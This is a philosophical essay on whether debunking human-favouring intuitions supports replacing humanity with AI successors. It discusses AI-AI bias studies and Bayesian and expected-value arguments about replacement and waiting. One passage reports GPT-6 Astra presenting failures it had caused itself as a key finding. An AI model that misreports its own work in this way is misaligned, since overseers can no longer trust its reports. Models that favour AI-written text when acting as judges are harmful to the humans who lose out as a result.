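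Developers then train models towards chosen behaviour. Kulveit notes that companies need their assistants to appear harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. According to him, Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 typically treated succession as a theoretical possibility while emphasising the protection of humans. In less controlled settings, models can face the opposite pressure. Users give time and help to chatbot characters that claim consciousness or form emotional bonds with them, which helps those characters spread. Such characters often promote partnership between humans and AI.

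Neither pressure has much to do with which future is better. A company would want a reassuring assistant even if AI successors would be wonderful, and a lonely user might keep talking to a chatbot that claimed to suffer even if it felt nothing. By the standard that critics apply to tribalism, both pressures are off-track processes too. A developer could instead try to train a model to reason well about ethics, but would rely on human moral beliefs to decide what good ethical reasoning looks like.

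### Do language models favour AI?

There is some evidence that language models prefer AI's work to people's. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues used human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models each wrote rival descriptions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, without being told who had written each description. They saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen human research assistants also chose, to show how much of the models' preference might reflect better writing.

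The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI description when the writer was GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models.

| Items | GPT-4 text, human judges | GPT-4 text, AI judges | GPT-3.5 text, human judges | GPT-3.5 text, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The humans also tended to choose GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so some of the models' preference may have been good judgement. The gap for products is much harder to explain that way. But only six people judged each set of items, and Laurito and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

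Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that the models might be responding to a familiar style or more polished writing rather than to AI authorship as such. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that online sellers often hire professionals and that academics work hard on their abstracts. Their measure of bias was also how far the models' preference exceeded that of humans. Even if style was the cause, they said, it would be "epistemically defective" to treat a description's style as evidence of a better product, and humans would still lose out. This is a good reply about fairness to human sellers, but a preference for a style is different from loyalty to a group, and only loyalty would resemble tribalism.

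A later analysis of the same data supports the explanation from style. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing. After adjustment for how much all the models favoured each writer's text and how much each judge favoured AI text in general, models preferred their own text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but could have missed one of three. Every model, however, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

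Żatuchin also found that the order of the descriptions strongly affected the models' choices, which is a serious defect in a judge but unrelated to favouring AI. In one set of trials, a model chose the first description 92% of the time, and in another, a different model chose the second about 90% of the time. In a typical set, order alone determined the choice on about 40% of the items.

Other experiments have found that models favour their own text. Żatuchin discusses one by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and the other written by a model. The models' bias towards the AI passage was about 15 points greater when they had written it. But a model's own passage repeats what the model would have answered anyway, so the model may have favoured the passage because it agreed with that answer. Żatuchin also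 reports that Chen and colleagues reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style.

Laurito's five models are now old, but newer ones may not be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

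Shortcomings like these could lead a model to prefer its own work even if it has no loyalty to AI. A model that overlooks a flaw while doing a task will probably overlook it again when judging the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra, running an experiment on other models, limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This mistake is hard to attribute to favouritism towards AI, because it made other AI systems look worse.

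Neither Laurito's experiments nor Epoch's tested how a model weighs an AI's interests against a human's, or whether it favours AIs succeeding humans. A model could prefer AI prose and still give moral answers that favour humans, especially if its developers had trained it to. But the results show that a judge can have systematic preferences without having evolved them.

If someone asks a model to choose between a philosopher's essay defending human survival and another model's essay favouring AI successors, the model might choose the second because of its style. To reduce this risk, the person could have one model rewrite both essays, then show them to several models in both orders. But if those models had learned from much the same text and their developers had similar aims, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

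People would do better to ask an AI for arguments than for a verdict. If a model found a flaw in Shiller's argument, or a better reason to want humanity to continue, they could examine the reasoning without trusting the model. But they would have to rely partly on their own moral intuitions, which they had hoped the AI would let them avoid.

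## If the argument works, does it favour AI successors or only lower confidence?

If the debunking argument succeeds, anyone who relied on the preference for humans loses a reason to think the human future is better without gaining a reason to think it is worse, because the argument is only an undercutting defeater.

Jaquet illustrates this with an imaginary pill that makes whoever swallows it believe that they know they have hands. Learning that you had taken the pill would give you no evidence that you lacked this knowledge, but Jaquet thinks you should suspend judgement about whether you have it. He uses the pill to answer people who defend speciesism with a strategy taken from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore's followers say they are surer that they know they have hands than they are of the sceptic's premises, so they reject a premise. Someone could likewise say they are surer that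 a human future would be better than they are of anything in the critic's argument. Jaquet replies that this strategy works only if nothing has undermined the certainty. A person who knew they had taken the pill would still feel certain but could no longer use that certainty as a premise.

So a successful debunking argument removes a premise, and what people should believe next depends on their other reasons. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about such an extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, it would be bad only because of how it happened, for instance because of the deaths and suffering. On further-loss views, the end of humanity would be an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity were gone. Someone who holds a further-loss view only because it seems obvious, and then stops trusting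 that impression, has less reason to reject an equivalence view but no new reason to accept pro-extinctionism.

### How discrediting one intuition can help another

To move from undercutting speciesism to calling it wrong, Jaquet relies on opposing intuitions about peaceful aliens and biological properties. He argues that when intuitions conflict, discovering that one is unjustified "tilts the balance in favor of another".

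This is good reasoning, and courts do something like it. If two witnesses disagree about whether the defendant was in a bar, and one turns out to have been drunk, the jury should give more credit to the other. But the jury then relies entirely on the sober witness. If she only glimpsed someone in a similar coat from across the street, the jurors should end up knowing little more than they did before anyone testified.

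The critic of valuing human survival also needs a reliable intuition that conflicts directly with the preference for a human future. Jaquet's two intuitions don't, because neither is about which beings should exist. One that does is the intuition that what a population is made of cannot make one world better than another. Some people find this obvious, but it is probably less common and less firm than the intuition that it would be wrong to let a peaceful alien die of a curable disease.

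Even if this kind of intuition were very reliable, it would imply only that two equally happy futures are equally good, whoever lives in them. To show that the AI future is better, the critic needs a claim about AI successors that has nothing to do with human psychology.

### Subtracting the suspect part of a belief

Jaquet writes his proposal to subtract whatever defective processes contribute as a formula. C1 is a person's actual credence, or degree of confidence, that humans matter more than other animals. C2 is the part that comes from cognitive dissonance about eating meat, and C3 is the part that comes from tribalism. The justified credence is then at best

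C1 − (C2 + C3)

Jaquet thinks the result is probably below 0.5, in which case the belief is unjustified overall. For AI successors, C2 drops out.

The formula assumes that each influence adds a fixed number of points, which usually isn't true. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim, and two influences each triple the odds. The odds rise to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. If both influences turn out to be worthless, the person should go back to even odds, or 0.5.

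Subtraction gives a different answer, which depends on how one measures each influence's contribution. Either influence alone would have raised the credence from 0.5 to 0.75, or 25 points. Subtracting 25 points twice from 0.9 leaves 0.4, so the person now thinks the claim is more likely false than true, although nothing has counted against it. One could instead measure each contribution by how far the credence would fall if only that influence were removed. It would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, or 15 points, and subtracting 15 points twice leaves 0.6.

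Jaquet probably means the smaller figure. He follows the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who writes of the credence that defective processes "uniquely" contribute, and he says that the unjustified amount is *at least* C2 + C3. On this reading, the formula correctly implies that the justified credence is no higher than 0.6, but that doesn't show that it should be below one half.

How far someone's confidence should drop depends on their other beliefs. Once Pam remembers the mushrooms, she should think it very unlikely that there is a kangaroo in her kitchen, because without the vision she falls back on her knowledge that kangaroos hardly ever break into houses. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about whether human futures are better than AI ones, so her case doesn't support an equally large drop in confidence about that. A hedonist who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter will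 fall back to a low credence that human futures are better, and someone with other reasons to value humanity will fall back to a higher one.

### An example in odds

The effect of debunking is easier to follow with odds. A human future has "special value" here if it is better than an AI future with the same amount of welfare. Ruth has no idea at first whether it does, so she starts at even odds.

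Ruth has a strong intuition that the human future is better. She thinks she would be four times as likely to have this intuition if special value were real as if it were not, so it counts 4 to 1 in favour. She also has an opposing intuition, that being made of flesh cannot matter in itself, which she counts 2 to 1 against. Together they give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of special value, so her credence is 0.67.

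Then she reads about tribalism and accepts the debunking argument. She now thinks she would have been almost as likely to have the pro-human intuition if humans had no special value, so she reduces its weight from 4:1 to 1.2:1. Her odds fall to 1.2:2, and her credence to 0.375.

She now thinks that special value is probably not real, as Jaquet's bridge predicts. But her credence fell below one half because of the opposing intuition. Without that intuition, her odds would have been 1.2 to 1, a credence of about 0.55.

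Ruth might ask where the opposing intuition comes from. Perhaps she works for an AI company and finds the thought comforting, for the reasons Kulveit describes. Or perhaps she learned as a child that skin colour doesn't affect how we should treat people, and has extended this lesson to a question about who should exist. If she also reduces the weight of this intuition to 1.2 to 1, the two cancel out and her credence returns to 0.5.

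The numbers are invented, and others would give different results. But whatever the numbers, weakening the pro-human intuition can only move Ruth back towards what her other evidence supports. A critic who wants her to stay at 0.375 has to defend that intuition.

### When would replacement be the better choice?

Ruth may still have to choose, or vote, without knowing whether special value is real. Suppose humanity could let AI successors take its place. Call the extra welfare in the AI future d, and the loss to people now alive c. S is how much special value is worth, if it is real, and p is Ruth's credence that it is. If she counts an uncertain value in proportion to its probability, as a gambler would count an uncertain prize, then replacement is better only if

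d > c + pS

The successors' extra welfare has to exceed the right-hand side. The table shows this threshold when c is 20 and S is 50.

| What Ruth thinks | Odds for special value | p | Bar for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts both intuitions | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 53.3 |
| She discounts the pro-human intuition | 0.6 to 1 | 0.375 | 38.75 |
| She discounts both | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 45 |
| She is certain there is no special value | 0 to 1 | 0 | 20 |

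The debunking argument lowers the threshold above which the successors' extra welfare, d, makes replacement better, from 53.3 to 38.75. It changes Ruth's verdict only if d lies between those two numbers. If d is 60, replacement was already better before she considered the argument, and if d is 30, it is still worse afterwards. No undercutting defeater could justify certainty that special value is an illusion, but even if she became certain, the threshold would not fall to zero, because people now alive would still lose something.

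Welfare is equal in the two futures a thousand years away, so d is zero and the AI future can't clear any bar. If nobody alive today would lose anything either, and Ruth gave no credence to special value, she should be indifferent between the two futures. The debunking argument alone can therefore support indifference at most, not a preference for AI successors.

The formula puts welfare and special value on a single scale, and some people would object that no amount of welfare could make up for the end of humanity. For them, S is infinite, so the slightest credence in special value rules out replacement. A belief that has just lost most of its support would then settle the question. A successionist could argue the same way from a tiny chance of infinite AI welfare, so it seems wiser to distrust both arguments.

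The loss to living people may also be smaller than it looks because, as Barnett stresses, advanced AI might save many of them from disease. But people could use AI in medicine without letting it replace them, so those benefits aren't a reason for replacement.

### What the people alive now would lose

Counting the losses of people who already exist doesn't require group loyalty. If successors took over by force, c would include billions of deaths, and an impartial Martian would count them all. The harder case is a gentle replacement, in which people stop having children.

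In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) gives reasons to think this would be a serious loss too. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it, and many would lose interest in projects that now matter to them. A cancer researcher, for example, usually doesn't expect a cure in her lifetime and works happily anyway, but she would see little point in continuing if nobody would be alive to benefit.

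The asteroid kills people's friends and children, which might explain their whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity is infertile and no child has been born for twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet James describes widespread apathy, and even food, music and sex have lost much of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after we die.

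If Scheffler is right, people are less selfish than they suppose. Everyone now alive will soon be dead, and people don't treat this as a catastrophe. In the infertile world, the only added misfortune is that some strangers will never be born, yet people do regard that as a catastrophe. Scheffler considers the objection that they are worried about who will look after them in old age, but he doubts that robot carers would leave them calm. He also doesn't think that people would be fine if they had always known they were the last generation, because they would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start.

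Scheffler admits that all this is conjecture, and it is slightly at odds with how calmly some people surveyed by Coleman and colleagues regarded extinction. But answering a survey is very different from living in a world without children. Scheffler also allows for exceptions, since people would still want relief from severe pain and friendship would probably still matter to them.

The conjecture is a problem for Shiller because his principle applies only when the loss to ourselves is comparatively small. His gentle replacement resembles James's infertile world with artificial creatures added. How much we would lose depends on whether those creatures could play the role that future humans play now.

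John Danaher argues that artificial offspring with a mix of human and non-human qualities would be a plausible, and perhaps better, way of providing the afterlife that Scheffler says we need. In a footnote, Scheffler discusses a similar case in which a new species of non-human persons appears just as humans die out. He thinks this might offer some consolation, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history was connected with ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species, partly because we could not imagine ourselves socially at home among them.

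Both may be right about different people. A mathematician could happily leave an unfinished proof to an AI. The cancer researcher could not leave her work to AI successors, because they have no cells and cannot get cancer, and parents who hope for grandchildren might not accept a substitute.

An evolutionary explanation doesn't debunk these losses. Scheffler grants that evolution easily explains why people want descendants to survive them, but says the desire can still be genuine, just as parental love can still be love when evolution explains it. That would be a weak reply if the question were whether the desire is justified, but c requires only that the desire exists. If the last humans would be in despair, an impartial observer has to count their despair, whatever caused it.

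A critic might say that the last humans would be making a mistake and would feel better once they understood it. Scheffler considers the possibility that activities would keep their value in an infertile world even if people lost confidence in them. He finds this implausible for cancer research and is less certain about intellectual work. Even if every activity kept its value, knowing this might not restore people's confidence.

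These losses are a weaker reason to preserve humanity than they might seem. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour continuing for now, but Handfield expects them eventually to favour a quicker end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Some generation has to be the last, and postponing replacement only passes the loss on to other people. The loss therefore can't be a reason for humanity to last for ever.

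### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Some philosophers think the end of humanity would be bad even if nobody was unhappy about it. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting the species to survive. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, which gives humans no advantage over equally happy AI successors. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and the right response to such value is to sustain it.

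Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, connects this with G. A. Cohen's broader idea that it is important to conserve valuable things that already exist. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, also appeals to a conservative disposition to preserve what we value, and denies that our strongest reasons to care about the future all come from a duty to promote the good. In a review of that book, Greaves lists Scheffler's reasons as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

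Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, explains Frick's view with the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza. People who treasure the Sphinx want it to last, but they don't want more Sphinxes. Finneron-Burns adds that humanity is more like a forest. Because trees die, anyone who wants a forest to last must want new trees, though not as many as possible. The Sphinx example also suggests why a person might refuse a better replacement, since few of the statue's admirers would let someone demolish it to make room for a finer one.

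Much depends on what gives humanity this value. Frick mentions our capacities for language, rational thought, moral understanding, art and science, and our sense of history. Finneron-Burns argues that such capacities matter by imagining a virus that permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but many people would say that humanity had not. But if these capacities are what count, AI systems that had them could carry on what was valuable about us. Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk, says his use of "humanity" should be read to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

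Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by machines counts as extinction even if the machines can do everything we can. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that the bodies matter because we feel kinship with our own kind and so care which species makes the discoveries. The critic attributes that feeling to tribalism. A defender who relies on human capacities is therefore fairly safe from the debunking argument but has no objection to suitable AI successors. Relying on kinship provides an objection, but one that is vulnerable to the argument.

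The idea of conserving existing things may avoid both problems. Someone who admires the Sphinx values that particular statue and its past, and she needn't be Egyptian to do so. A Martian historian could want humanity to continue because it is an old and remarkable civilisation, and could feel the same about an old civilisation of AIs that someone proposed to replace with humans. Tribalism can't explain this attitude, because it favours whichever civilisation already exists.

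Another bias might explain it, though. People tend to overvalue what they have because they have it, and a critic could build a new debunking argument on this tendency. That argument would be harder to defend than the one from tribalism, where the critic can cite racism as an example of the harm tribalism does. Some resistance to change is foolish, but most people would say that someone who refuses to swap an old friend for a more amusing one understands something about value.

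If Ruth finds the conservative idea somewhat persuasive, she might count it 1.5 to 1 in favour of special value. Her odds after discounting the pro-human intuition would then be 0.9 to 1 instead of 0.6 to 1, which is a credence of 0.47. The bar for replacement would rise from 38.75 to about 43.7.

### Doubts about consciousness, and the option of waiting

So far d has been known, but nobody knows how much welfare AI successors would have, if any. Suppose the human future contains 100 units of welfare, and the AI future contains 150 if the successors are conscious and none if they aren't. Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that they are conscious, so she should expect 90 units from the AI future, which makes d −10. For d to clear the bar of 38.75, the successors would need about 231 units if conscious, more than twice as much as the humans.

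The debunking argument weakens some doubts about whether AI systems are conscious. Tribalism leads people to underrate the minds of outsiders, so a gut feeling that no machine could suffer deserves little weight. But a person may doubt that AI systems are conscious because she has studied theories of consciousness and found that they disagree. Her doubt doesn't depend on loyalty to humans, and it would be just as reasonable if she hoped the machines were conscious.

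A further reason for caution is that replacement is irreversible. If humans stay, they can still hand over to AI successors later, but once they are gone they can't change their minds. The successors might grow new humans from stored DNA, but those humans would have no human parents and no living community to learn a language from.

Suppose that d is 45 and Ruth's credence in special value is 0.375. If special value is real, replacement makes things worse by 25 (45 − 20 − 50). If it isn't, replacement makes things better by 25 (45 − 20). Replacing humanity now therefore has an expected gain of 0.625 × 25 − 0.375 × 25, or 6.25. But if people could wait until they knew whether special value was real, they would replace humanity only if it wasn't, and the expected gain would be 0.625 × 25, or about 15.6. Waiting would be better as long as the delay reduced that expected gain by less than about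 9.4.

In this example, waiting is most valuable when Ruth's credence is one half, where it is worth 12.5, because people gain most from further information when they are most unsure. The debunking argument leaves her undecided once she has discounted both intuitions, so it strengthens the case against doing anything permanent.

The calculation assumes that people could eventually find out whether special value is real, and perhaps they never will. Philosophers have argued about Sidgwick's dualism for 150 years without settling it. But people might learn more about whether AI systems are conscious and how well their lives go, and that would also improve the decision. The calculation also assumes that humans could still choose later, which they might not be able to do if they had already given AI systems control.

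Pointing to tribalism seems unlikely to debunk this reason, because it doesn't mention humans. It would be an equally good reason for a civilisation of AIs not to rush into letting humans replace them. It also counts against creating billions of conscious AIs in a hurry, since nobody could undo that without killing them. Some people who call for patience may be looking for an excuse to keep humans in charge for ever, but their motives don't change the arithmetic.

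### What if the successors would be far happier?

A successionist can accept all of this and answer that the numbers are too small. Shiller expects the successors to live much better lives than humans do. Finneron-Burns, who doesn't share his conclusion, writes that minds running on machines would not catch diseases, might live much longer than we do, could be free of physical pain and might need to do very little work.

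If these advantages made d equal to 500, replacement would clear the bar of 53.3 that Ruth set when she still trusted her pro-human intuition. This is the best argument for AI successors, and it doesn't depend on any claim about evolution. Waiting to find out whether special value is real would also be pointless, since even certainty that it is would only raise the bar to 70.

It would still make sense to wait to find out whether the successors would be conscious, and waiting would matter more the larger the stakes. A mistake would lose the whole future, while a century's delay would lose only about one ten-thousandth of it if successors could flourish for a million years.

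Defenders of human survival can also question whether the gap in welfare would be so large. The right comparison is with the best future humans could have, not with human life today. Technology that could design minds free of pain and disease could probably improve human bodies a good deal too. If it raised human welfare by 460 units, d would fall from 500 to 40, which is within the narrow range where the answer depends on Ruth's opinion of tribalism.

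Creating AI successors may not require replacing humans. If AI systems could settle a thousand similar planets, leaving one of them to humans would reduce the AI systems' total welfare by about a thousandth. Replacing humans would then add very little to the benefit of creating the successors. Shiller can reply that a single planet could still support billions of lives much better than ours, which is a large gain even if it is a small share of the total. That reply succeeds only if the extra welfare on that planet would outweigh what its human inhabitants would lose, plus any special value humanity may have.
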